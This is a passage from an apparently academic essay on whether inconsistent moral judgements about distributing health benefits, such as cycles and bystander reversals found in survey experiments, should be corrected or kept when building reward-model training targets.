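If this is how people judge, the second premise looks strong. Slovic describes two defensible ways to value lives: either each additional life counts as much as the first, or large losses are disproportionately bad because they threaten a whole community. Neither allows additional lives to count for less and less. Nor does Voorhoeve's own view, Aggregate Relevant Claims, which counts every relevant claim in full.

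The first premise is weaker. Voorhoeve points out that to explain why people think no number of headaches can outweigh a life, we must assume that the total felt importance of headaches approaches a ceiling below the importance of a life. The ceiling for paraplegias must be above the importance of a life, because people do think enough paraplegias can outweigh one. But research suggests that our untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm has no ceiling. Education also seems to change this sense. Kindergartners put the number 3 in the middle of a line from 0 to 10, while fourth-graders put it about three-tenths of the way along. How people place numbers on a line may also have little to do with how they value lives.

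The point about logarithms is correct, but a ceiling may not be necessary in practice. Suppose one death feels like 100 units of badness, one paraplegia like 20 and one headache like 1, and each tenfold increase in the number of victims adds as much feeling as the first victim did. Ten thousand paraplegias then feel as bad as one death. A headache for everyone alive would feel like only about 11 units, and it would take 10⁹⁹ headaches to match the death, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone trying larger and larger numbers would give up long before that and answer that no number is enough.

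This person would also switch far too late in the paraplegia case. If every victim counted equally, six paraplegias would outweigh the death, but the person does not switch until there are more than ten thousand. A developer correcting for fading feeling would therefore make the system switch sooner, while one correcting for the similarity heuristic would make it switch later in cases like B. The developer cannot tell which correction to make from survey answers that record only that people switch.

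There is little direct evidence that concern fades as the number of people at risk grows. Slovic cites a study in which people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Voorhoeve objects that results like this concern the share of people saved. The respondents asked for 60% of the smaller group and 34% of the larger one, so they may have been thinking about percentages rather than becoming less sensitive to large numbers.

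The third premise is in dispute too. Philosophers including Alastair Norcross, John Broome and Michael Huemer distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Pummer, in *Intuitions about large number cases*, considers whether some number of mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of torture for one person. He argues that answering no has decent intuitive support that does not depend on grasping large numbers. If he is right, showing that people cannot imagine a billion hangnails is not enough to debunk their answer.

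### Ignoring how many people pay

Some people seem to stop responding to group size while groups are still small. In *Us and Them*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014) had 383 students in Munich play games with small amounts of real money. In one game, a decider chose how many tokens, from 0 to 10, to give a poor receiver, and every payer lost that number of tokens. The receiver started with 5 tokens and each payer with 15. The decider gained nothing. There were 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers, and each student saw only one group size.

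The average choice fell by about a third between one payer and three, then barely changed, at 3.32 tokens with six payers and 3.40 with forty. So with forty payers, the average decider gave the receiver 3.4 tokens at a total cost to the payers of 136. The students could hardly have missed this, because the screen displayed the group's total payoff.

*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016) describes a second experiment by the same researchers, with 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers. In one game, where the decider gained as well as the receiver, deciders chose 5.6 units on average when there were 32 payers, creating total benefits of 11.2 and total costs of 179.2.

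Some people behave this way because of a value they hold. In the first game, a follower of leximin would choose 5 units however many payers there were, because that brings everyone to 10 tokens. Schumacher and colleagues used separate games to classify the students in the Munich experiment, and 31.5% came closest to leximin. Those students chose about as much with forty payers (4.61) as with one (5.00). The few students who cared most about the total chose 5.63 with one payer and 1.60 with forty.

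The second experiment separated these motives better. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% of participants ignored group size in at least one type of game, even though they cared about everyone's payoff. The debunking argument is fairly strong for these people, because they responded to how much each payer lost but ignored how many payers there were, and neither selfishness nor a wish for equality explains that.

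The researchers described the Munich results with a formula in which the payers' combined weight levels off as their number grows. Voorhoeve found no such ceiling in the research on our sense of number. A logarithmic response would have shown up in the results, since the logarithm of 40 is about twice that of 6. But we can infer little about a million people from a flat response up to 40. The payers' losses were also similar in size to the receiver's gain, whereas a headache is far less bad than a death.

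Schumacher and colleagues suggest that people put themselves in the position of one representative payer because nobody can imagine being a whole group. They take this idea from Adam Smith, as Voorhoeve does when he defends the refusal to add up headaches. He derives a value from the same mental process that they blame for a mistake. The two arguments don't conflict in this game, because a payer who loses a token has a claim not much weaker than that of the receiver who gains one, so Aggregate Relevant Claims would count all forty payers.

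The effect of group size also depends on what people are deciding. *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) compared groups of 4 and 200. People were less willing to give voluntarily in the larger group, but their votes on redistribution across the whole group did not depend on its size. Judgements about individual giving may therefore be a poor substitute for judgements about policy.

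### Proportions, and equality in larger groups

*A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking* (Bartels and Burnett, 2011) discusses an earlier study in which participants could save 225 of 300 people in one city from anthrax or 230 of 920 in another. Nearly half preferred to save the 225, a larger proportion but a smaller number.

Thinking in proportions could cause bystander reversals. Suppose a rescue in the second city would at first save 230 of the 240 people at risk there, or 96%, and most people choose that rescue. Then officials discover another 680 victims in that city whom nobody can save. The rescue would now save only 25% of those at risk, and some people may switch to the first city, although the 680 will die whichever city gets help.

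Bartels and Burnett tested whether this way of thinking depends on seeing the victims as a group. On a computer screen, figures representing the people or animals at risk either moved into place together or arrived separately, but the final pictures were identical. Among 30 students, the average preference for the larger proportion, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 when the figures moved together and 0.34 when they arrived separately. In a second experiment, 50 students judged which choice was morally required, and their answers shifted in the same direction. The shift was larger among students who saw the issue as closely tied to their core moral convictions.

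The samples are small, but the design is directly relevant to the second premise. Whether stick figures march onto a screen together should not affect whom to save. Proportions might matter, however, if saving most of a city's residents preserves a community, as in Slovic's second way of valuing lives. When participants in the anthrax study reflected on the conflict, most thought that saving the greater number was generally right but did not treat it as the only thing that mattered. A blanket correction for proportions might therefore remove something they care about along with the effect of the animation.

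*N-Equality in Allocations*, by Garcia, Tor and Limberg, reports that people who divide resources among others become less concerned about inequality and more willing to favour efficiency as the number of recipients grows. Such a person might give priority to Ana when she and Ben are the clinic's only patients, but favour Ben's larger gain once Carl arrives. The egalitarian formula that compares average welfare with the average gap produces the same reversal, so we cannot tell from the choice alone whether the person followed a principle or became less attentive to inequality.

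Garcia and colleagues attribute the effect to social comparison, an explanation that gives the debunking argument less support. If people in large groups compare themselves with each other less, inequality may hurt them less, and an allocator who worries less about it would be responding to something that matters. If only the allocator's attention has changed, the recipients mind the inequality as much as before, and the second premise holds.

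## Which reversals survive comparison, reflection and explanation

Researchers cannot always tell from choices alone whether a reversal reflects a principle or a lapse of attention. They can learn more by putting the options side by side, showing people that their answers conflict, or asking for reasons. If the reversal then disappears, it was probably a slip. People who keep it probably mean it, though they may instead be clinging to a mistake or failing to understand the objection.

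### Side by side or one at a time

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, recounts a 1996 experiment in which the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two dictionaries. One was in perfect condition, and the other had a torn cover but twice as many entries. People who saw only one dictionary (separate evaluation) offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both (joint evaluation) offered more for the one with more entries. The usual explanation is that anyone can tell a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a dictionary should have until they see another one.

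The number of lives a project saves is hard to judge on its own for the same reason. In later research by Hsee and others, people were willing to give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100 when they saw only one of the figures, but almost twice as much for 200 when they saw both.

Erlandsson ran ten online experiments, with 9,187 valid responses, on features that tend to attract help. Participants read about medical projects that cost the same and would each treat a few patients. Some rated a single project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and some had to choose between two. In each pair below, the first project has the attractive feature and the second treats two more patients.

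| Pair of projects | Responses in the experiment | Separate ratings | Joint ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 patients in need, or 6 of 100 | 872 | 78% | 61% | 46% |
| 4 of 5 patients in need, or 6 of 100 | 778 | 77% | 56% | 38% |
| 1 relative, or 3 strangers | 863 | 58% | 38% | 70% |
| 4 Americans, or 6 Poles (asked of Americans) | 855 | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| 1 identified child with cancer, or 3 unidentified | 845 | 51% | 12% | 13% |
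| 1 identified COVID-19 patient, or 3 unidentified | 1,135 | 46% | 8% | 13% |
| 4 patients now, or 6 in a year | 951 | 49% | 63% | 80% |
| 4 children, or 6 adults | 935 | 48% | 38% | 60% |
| 4 patients with healthy habits, or 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | 982 | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 4 women, or 6 men | 971 | 46% | 18% | 31% |

Figures above 50% favour the first project. For separate ratings, the figure is the chance that a random reader of the first project gave a higher rating than a random reader of the second. For joint ratings, it is the share of people who rated the first project higher, with ties split evenly.

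When people rated projects separately, the number of patients barely affected their ratings. A project for six children scored 69 on average, and one for four children scored 65. When the patients had healthy habits, the project for four scored a point higher than the project for six. People gave the number of patients more weight when they evaluated projects jointly. The largest shift was against identified patients, and a preference for one identified person over three others does not survive comparison.

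All ten pairs set the number of people helped against something else, but only the first two also vary the number of people in need, so they come closest to testing a bystander reversal. When one project would treat four out of four patients and the other six out of 100, 46% chose the four. Presumably hardly anyone would have done so if the second project's list had left out the 94 patients whom neither project would treat. Erlandsson did not run that comparison, so the size of the shift is a guess, but it is probably large. Side-by-side comparison weakened people's attraction to high proportions but did not eliminate it.

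Comparison sometimes favours the smaller group. Treating four patients now and treating six a year from now received almost the same separate ratings (69 and 70), but 80% chose the four when they had to pick. A year's delay, like a number of entries, seems to mean little until people have something to compare it with. So joint evaluation draws attention to whatever differs between the options, whether or not that difference deserves so much weight. Erlandsson also made participants repeat the details of the projects and screened out those who got them wrong, which must have made the numbers even more salient. No project treated more than six people, so the results provide little evidence about cases with thousands.

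Reward models are usually trained on forced choices, which don't let people call two options equal. When one project would treat six women and the other six men, 34 of 75 participants rated the projects equally and 63 divided the money equally. Of the 80 people who had to choose, 62 chose the women, even though the instructions suggested using a random number generator if they found the projects equally attractive. Erlandsson proposes that people first try to express the view that is easiest to justify, in this case that women and men count equally, and fall back on the next easiest if the format rules that out. A developer who collected only forced choices would learn a strong preference that few people express when they can call the options equal.

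Separate evaluation cannot show whether a cycle is a mistake. If people rate A, B and C one at a time, the ratings will form an order whatever people think of the options. The similarity heuristic and the principle Aggregate Relevant Claims both apply only when someone compares options, so separate evaluation would remove the influence of both.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people decide for themselves which of their choices were mistakes. Their experiment was about gambles with small sums of money and not about whom to help, but some of the rules it tested have close relatives in distribution. It had three stages:

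1. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, looked at six rules of rational choice. For each, they said whether they wanted the rule to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves.
2. They chose between gambles that earlier research had shown to produce violations of the rules.
3. Whenever a choice broke a rule they had picked, they saw the two together. They could then change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

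About 85% of participants picked each rule, and about 10% picked its opposite, which the researchers included to catch people who would agree to anything. People who picked a rule were no better at following it than people who didn't. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

Three of the rules are relevant to reversals. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that an option chosen from three is still chosen when one of the other two is removed. Aggregate Relevant Claims breaks this rule when the health manager has three options. Branch independence requires that the choice between two gambles does not depend on a prize that both offer with the same probability, so it resembles separability.

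| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed something but were still inconsistent, or changed the choice and dropped the rule as well.)

Taken at face value, these figures favour correcting cycles, but some of the apparent reflection may just be obedience to whatever rule is on the screen. In a follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck presented 500 people online with the single rule that mixing the same third gamble into two others should not change which of the two is better. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule they had picked in 31% of conflicts, whether they had picked this rule or its opposite.

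The participants also took a test with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% versus 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% versus 30%). If careful thought led people to accept the rule, we would expect the higher scorers to be the ones who more often changed their choices.

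Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested the violations more fairly. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which could make the standard ones look better than they are. They used gambles in which a person might have a reason to break the rule, such as avoiding regret, and let everyone revise every answer. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it.

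With 237 participants and four rules, there were 948 cases to classify. About a quarter were clear violations, either intentional or mistaken, and around 70% of these were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for both transitivity and branch independence. Only 40% of participants had wanted branch independence to determine their choices, compared with 82% in the original experiment.

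Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) partly agree with each of the other two teams. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, they reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They concluded that people see violations of the irrelevant-alternatives rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for the other four rules. They suggest people may not recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when someone points it out.

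The studies may disagree about transitivity because they used different gambles. If Herweg and colleagues' participants had a reason for their cycles and Nielsen and Rehbeck's did not, both results make sense. By analogy, we might expect people to give up a cycle that came from the similarity heuristic but keep one that came from respect for a dying person. This is speculative, and Herweg and colleagues found much the same behaviour when they presented the gambles in a format that earlier research had found to weaken the effects of regret.

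### Reversals that people plan in advance

People can also reflect on a reversal before they make it. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes two equally deserving households and 20 lottery tickets, one of which will win a cash prize. Household A already holds the ten red tickets, through no merit of its own, and the participant divides the ten blue ones. Most people give all ten to household B, so each household has an even chance. They then learn that the winning ticket is blue, and may divide the blue tickets again. Most now give each household five.

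Each decision seems fair, but together they give A a 75% chance of winning: 50% from the red tickets, plus half of the 50% chance that the winning ticket is blue. If the aim was to give both households an even chance from the start, the second decision prevents that.

No one is added to the case, so this is not one of the four kinds of reversal, but the experiment shows how to tell whether people are changing their minds or following a rule. If people want even chances at the outset but know that they will be tempted to redivide the tickets later, they should welcome a way to prevent themselves from doing so, and a plan made in advance should leave the blue tickets with B. If they instead follow a simple rule, such as evening out any difference due to luck, they should want to stay free to redivide the tickets and should include the second division in their plan.

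About 40% of participants preferred to commit themselves and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, which seems to favour the first explanation. But the people most prone to switch were disproportionately likely to want flexibility, and many of those who chose commitment may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. When participants had to plan in advance, many planned to switch. The pattern also did not fade with experience. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule, which they call naive. A reversal can therefore be entirely deliberate even when it follows a rule that the researchers consider too simple.

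The same idea applies to one-sided switches. Anyone who told Luptakova and Voorhoeve how many milder cases would equal 100 fatal ones was in effect planning to switch once there were more milder cases than that. This is some evidence that people don't make such switches merely by accident, though it doesn't show that they chose the right number.

### Fifteen years of answers from Osnabrück

*A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time* (Gaertner, 2011) compared five cohorts of Osnabrück students, 418 people in all, on two of the situations described earlier, those about the disabled person and workers' rights. The table gives the percentage of students with each pattern of answers.

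| Year | Students | Disabled person, always | Disabled person, then switched | Workers' rights, always | Workers' rights, then switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 72 | 20 | 74 | 9 |
| 1990 | 93 | 58 | 32 | 55 | 24 |
| 1993 | 81 | 49 | 38 | 59 | 21 |
| 2002 | 80 | 40 | 46 | 53 | 21 |
| 2003 | 99 | 32 | 52 | 36 | 32 |

Students' first answers changed much less. In 1989, 92% chose the disabled person over a single child, and in 2003, 86% did. This decline was not statistically significant once Gaertner controlled for age, gender, work experience and family background, but the rise in switching remained significant. A reward model fitted to the 1989 answers would have been badly out of date by 2003, but a developer who asked only about the disabled person against one child would hardly have noticed.

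The change need not mean that either cohort was confused. In the simple additive model, a student who put somewhat more value on each child's education could still help the disabled person rather than one child, but would need fewer extra children before switching. Gaertner points out that German universities were short of money by then and that the country had done poorly in international school tests, so later students may well have valued education more. The cohorts were made up of different people, so we can't tell from the figures whether any individual's judgements changed.

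Stable answers over the 15 years would not have shown that the students were right, since prejudices can last much longer. Gaertner borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until neither needs further revision. He tentatively suggests that the students were in one such state around 1989–90 and perhaps in another around 2002–03. But the questionnaire never asked anyone to revise an answer in light of a principle, so similar answers in neighbouring years are weak evidence of an equilibrium.

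### Reasons

Several of Gaertner's students wrote that investing in education makes the whole country richer. A student who switches for this reason is counting benefits to people outside the case, while one who switches because more children will get help is counting only benefits to the children. Both might answer 0011, but they could answer differently if the children were about to emigrate. A reward model trained on the answers alone would have no basis for following one student's reasoning rather than the other's.

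Gaertner also recalls experiments by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel, who asked people to divide goods between two recipients. The numbers for how much each recipient would benefit from the goods stayed the same, but what they represented varied. When the numbers represented needs, most people gave priority to the worse-off recipient. When they represented tastes, the most common answer was the division with the largest total benefit. When they represented the recipients' beliefs about the goods, many people split the goods equally. People's reasons evidently depended on what the numbers represented, so giving different answers in two cases with identical numbers is not necessarily inconsistent.

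The reasons people give can also count against their choice, as in the similarity experiment, where many cited a small difference in severity. But people may give a reason because it is easy to defend rather than because it influenced them. Erlandsson's account of the choice between women and men suggests that ease of justification also influences the choice itself.

Researchers can also give people arguments for and against their choices. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did this in 1974 with choices between gambles, and few people changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants and no real money at stake, but Herweg and colleagues report that later experiments with proper payments confirmed the result. An answer that someone keeps after hearing a good counterargument is better supported than one nobody has challenged, provided the person understood the argument.

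None of these experiments tested two-sided reversals, showed people a cycle in their own choices about whom to help, challenged someone's refusal to let headaches outweigh a life, or had participants discuss cases with each other and then answer again. The evidence on bystander reversals consists of an analogy with gambles and Erlandsson's two experiments on proportions.

Nielsen and Rehbeck say that researchers could use their method to study rules for social choice, and it would suit two-sided reversals well. One example is the doctor who would save two lives separately but not as a package. An experimenter could first ask whether the doctor wants to follow the rule that anyone who favours one side in each of two choices should favour the same side in the package. The experimenter would then show the doctor the conflict, and the doctor could change any of the three answers or drop the rule.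 Anyone whose choices form a cycle must break this rule at some point, so the experiment could also show whether people would rather give up the rule or the choices that form the cycle.

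## When a judgement may be replaced by a corrected one

Most people whose answers become training data never have a chance to revise them, so a developer who wants to remove a reversal has to work out what they should have said. Replacing someone's actual judgement with the one they would make under better conditions, such as with more information or more time to reflect, is called idealisation.

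Two reversals from earlier sections make good test cases. The first is a cycle from the similarity experiment by Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace. It involves three groups: 48 people with a very mild problem (A), 27 with a slightly worse one (B), and 19 with one that is worse still (C). Some participants would treat A rather than B and B rather than C, but C rather than A. The second is a bystander reversal at the clinic. Someone favours plan X, which is better for Ana, over plan Y, which is better for Ben. When Carl arrives, they switch to Y, although Carl fares the same under both plans.

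### The argument for correcting

1. A training target should be what people would judge under better conditions.
2. Under those conditions, the reversal would disappear.
3. A developer can know this, and know which judgement would replace it, without imposing a moral theory of their own.
4. So the developer should build the target so that the reversal disappears.

The first premise has a long history in ethics. In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed ideal observer theories, in which what is right depends on what a well-informed, impartial observer would approve of. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defends a similar idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI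 should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were.

The main objection is that an idealised judge may have little in common with the person it is supposed to represent. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". It is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the judgement, medium if they would need a long education first, and long if they would find the judgement incomprehensible. He thinks someone helping a friend should stay within a short distance, and should accept the friend's judgement if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allows an AI to go further, but wants distant extrapolations to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Developers who choose a training target are people deciding for other people, so the rule for friends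 seems the right one for them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises another problem with using informed preferences as a target. Using them makes sense when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's values also drift, adapt to oppressive circumstances, or change because someone decides to live differently. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so idealisation doesn't tell us which to use.

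One defence of the second premise appeals to the meaning of "better". The philosopher Daniel Hausman, following Broome, argues that if x is better than y all things considered, and y is better than z, then x must be better than z. A clear thinker would therefore give up any cycle. Another defence is the money pump. Someone with our cycle who starts with A would pay a little to swap it for C, then to swap C for B, and then to swap B for A, ending up with A and less money.

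Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people who reason well may still be inconsistent. They criticise preference purification, the practice in economics of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences behind them. They argue that this practice assumes a perfectly consistent chooser inside each person's faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

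They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If SuperReasoner concluded that fruit was better, he would take the fruit. But he might have no fact that determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, even though he knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake is. He would then make no mistake by taking whichever was displayed more prominently, so his choices could be as inconsistent as Joe's.

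A SuperReasoner who disliked inequality could also switch from X to Y when Carl arrived, because the gaps between Carl and the others matter to him. The second premise is therefore doubtful for bystander reversals, but it is much more plausible for our cycle. In other choices, the participants cared about the size of each patient's gain, and many ignored it when choosing between A and B only because the two gains looked alike.

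Defenders of correcting may not need to assume an inner chooser. In *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. A defender could look for the consistent set of judgements closest to the person's actual ones, without claiming anything about how the person thinks. But that relies more on the third premise, because the developer must be able to say which set is closest and why closeness matters.

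### Knowing which answer to change

Some choices are easy to identify as mistakes. Infante and colleagues mention households that buy energy on a needlessly expensive tariff. The energy is the same on a cheaper tariff and everyone would rather pay less, so we can call the choice a mistake without any theory of what is good for people.

Their other examples are harder. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from that whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. Similarly, in the clinic case, separability implies that Carl's arrival should not change the choice between X and Y, but it doesn't determine which plan is right.

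The cycle shows why looking for the closest consistent judgements isn't enough. The person chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and changing any one of these choices produces a consistent order:

- Changing the choice between A and B gives B, C, A.
- Changing the choice between B and C gives C, A, B.
- Changing the choice between A and C gives A, B, C.

All three orders are equally close to the original answers. All four standard views of distribution support a different order, C, B, A, which takes two changes to reach. A developer can justify that order only with evidence from outside the cycle, such as participants' written explanations and their choices in other pairs.

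People who correct themselves face a similar difficulty. Infante and colleagues retell a story about the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his own choices broke the axioms he had developed for rational choice under uncertainty. The table shows two pairs of gambles as lotteries with a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
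| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, just as Carl fares the same under both plans. Savage decided that these tickets should not affect his choice. He then realised that he would not give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

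Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage changing his own choice. But he resolved the conflict by consulting a third choice that he felt surer about, and they see no reason to think that this method gives the only correct answer. Someone else might accept the same axiom and switch to gamble 2 instead. A developer who made the change on Savage's behalf would be guessing which of his feelings he trusted most.

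More data on people's choices will not remove the guesswork. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the errors they make. The same choices could come from someone pursuing their goals imperfectly or from someone trying to frustrate their own goals, and even a rule favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This fits the similarity heuristic well, since ignoring a difference that looks small saves effort. It is still an assumption about people, but it doesn't require a view on how to distribute benefits.

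Infante and colleagues also describe a more modest way to make data consistent, which they call regularisation. An economic model might give every job seeker one home address, although some people have two and others have none. An economist can assign these addresses more or less arbitrarily without claiming to know where people really live. Similarly, a developer who needs a scalar reward may have to put A, B and C in some order. This is reasonable as long as the developer doesn't present that order as what people truly think.

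### The argument for respecting

1. People's judgements about cases are evidence of how we should distribute benefits.
2. The principles that reversals break are disputed moral claims, so breaking one does not show that a judgement is mistaken.
3. A public system needs the acceptance of the people it governs.
4. So the target should reproduce a reversal unless there is independent evidence that it is a mistake.

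The first premise relies on the method of reflective equilibrium between principles and judgements about cases. Kneer and Viehoff note that philosophers on every side of the aggregation debate use this method, which gives judgements about cases some initial authority. They think a judgement loses some of this authority if only one social group shares it or if it has a debunking explanation.

However, quick survey answers may not be the kind of judgement reflective equilibrium needs. Voorhoeve points out that respondents face unfamiliar questions, have little chance to deliberate, and often answer inconsistently. He regards their answers as imperfect signs of what they would stand by. The method also involves revising judgements, so it can equally support idealisation. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the goal of a friendly AI in terms of the possible reflective equilibria of the whole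 human species.

The second premise is strong for separability, which many egalitarians reject for considered reasons. It is weaker for transitivity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational people need not be able to rank every pair of options. Such people can avoid money pumps by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down. Money pumps are a poor argument against our cycle, because the same rule would protect someone who has it. They would swap A for C but then refuse B, which is worse than the A they gave up.

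But avoiding exploitation does not make the three judgements true together, and Hausman's point about the meaning of "better" still applies. Voorhoeve's defence of cycles under Aggregate Relevant Claims does not cover this cycle, because that principle cannot produce it. Someone who could not rank A against B, or B against C, might have chosen in a cycle only because they had to pick in the experiment. They would have made no mistake, but a target that copied their picks would encode preferences they never had.

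### Public acceptance

The third premise concerns legitimacy, a public body's right to impose its decisions. Kneer and Viehoff credit Luptakova and Voorhoeve with the point that a health policy needs more than a good moral theory to support it. A public institution would be less legitimate if many citizens could not accept its principles. Kneer and Viehoff think this should matter especially to people who refuse to add up headaches, because that refusal and the concern for legitimacy may both come from the conviction that social arrangements must be justifiable to each person.

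Voorhoeve describes what can happen when a ranking lacks acceptance. In 1990 a commission in Oregon proposed to rank treatments under Medicaid, the public health scheme for the poor, by their cost per quality-adjusted life year. The ranking placed capping teeth above treating terminal appendicitis. This helped cause a public outcry, and the state abandoned the ranking.

Public rejection can show that a ranking is unacceptable without showing which principle should replace it. The outcry over the commission's ranking fits two explanations. A common one is that the commission gave too little weight to severe illness. Voorhoeve suggests another, that many people object to any ranking in which enough small benefits can outweigh a life. The Norwegian committee's proposal to count large burdens three times as heavily would address the first complaint, but tooth capping would still come first if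 treating appendicitis cost more than three times as much per quality-adjusted life year.

Acceptance can also rest on error. If people saw the options only in the layout of the similarity experiment, where the numbers of patients stood out, they might accept treating A before B, then change their minds after seeing the gains side by side. Their first acceptance would count for little, like a patient's consent to an operation the doctor has misdescribed.

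A related objection is that copying a heuristic respects nobody's values. The participants who chose A over B mostly cared about severity and total benefit, which this choice neglects, so it is hard to see how a system would respect them by repeating the oversight. But this objection requires good evidence of an oversight. Without that requirement, critics could use it to justify correcting any judgement that fits their theory badly.

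### Positions in between

A developer could compromise by correcting only the reversals that people disown. The developer would show people the conflict, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with gambles, and let them decide what to change. This fits Yudkowsky's rule for friends, and the developer doesn't have to choose among the three ways of breaking a cycle. But people may defer to whatever rule they are shown, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seem to have done. Showing people an argument on each side would reduce this problem but make each judgement slower and more expensive to collect.

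A developer can also stay uncertain about what a reversal means. Suppose the developer is 65% confident that the switch from X to Y expresses a dislike of inequality, and 35% confident that the person just lost track of Ana once there were three patients. On the egalitarian score used earlier, Y is ahead by 0.11 with Carl present, and X is ahead by 0.25 without him. Multiplying each gap by the developer's confidence in the matching explanation gives 0.07 for Y and 0.09 for X, so the developer would choose X.

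That score is an average per person. If the developer uses totals instead, the gaps become 0.33 and 0.50, the weighted figures become 0.22 and 0.18, and Y wins. When the number of patients is fixed, totals and averages always rank plans in the same order, so the developer cannot tell from the person's choices which to use. Weighing the two readings requires a common scale, and these answers don't provide one.

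A system could avoid this by acting only where the readings agree. When people's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer rather than guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. But a clinic still has to adopt one of the plans, and if the system hands the decision to a manager who uses the similarity heuristic, the manager will make the same mistake.

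Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose taking the target from agreed norms rather than from preferences. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Annotators who compare answers for helpfulness are already applying a standard, so their choices serve as evidence about that standard rather than as the target. The standard should suit the system's role, and everyone with a stake in it should help negotiate it. For example, they suggest that copyright holders might get a veto over a model that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the results. A hospital's patients and staff could likewise agree that treating minor complaints must never take money from life-saving treatment.

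The developer then has to ask whether the participant's choice applies the agreed norm correctly, rather than what the participant would have chosen under ideal conditions. If the norm is to help the sicker group whenever that also does more good in total, choosing A over B clearly misapplies it.

But people still have to agree on the norm, and the same disagreements about inequality and large numbers would come up as they negotiated it. They might also accept a norm in the abstract and reject what follows from it, as Oregon's public might have done with cost-effectiveness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many existing social norms are oppressive, so the agreement can't just record current practice.

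### The cycle and the clinic

The positions lead to different targets in the two test cases.

| Position | Cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Bystander reversal (X before Carl arrives, Y afterwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | C, then B, then A | The same plan before and after, but separability does not say which |
| Respect | Keep all three choices, unless the evidence of a mistake is strong enough | X before, Y after |
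| Correct what people disown | Whatever order the person settles on after seeing the cycle | Keep the switch unless the person says Carl should not matter |
| Stay uncertain | C over A, with the other two pairs left open | X before, with the choice left open afterwards |
| Follow agreed norms | C, then B, then A, if the norm gives weight to both severity and total benefit | Depends on whether the norm counts inequality between patients |

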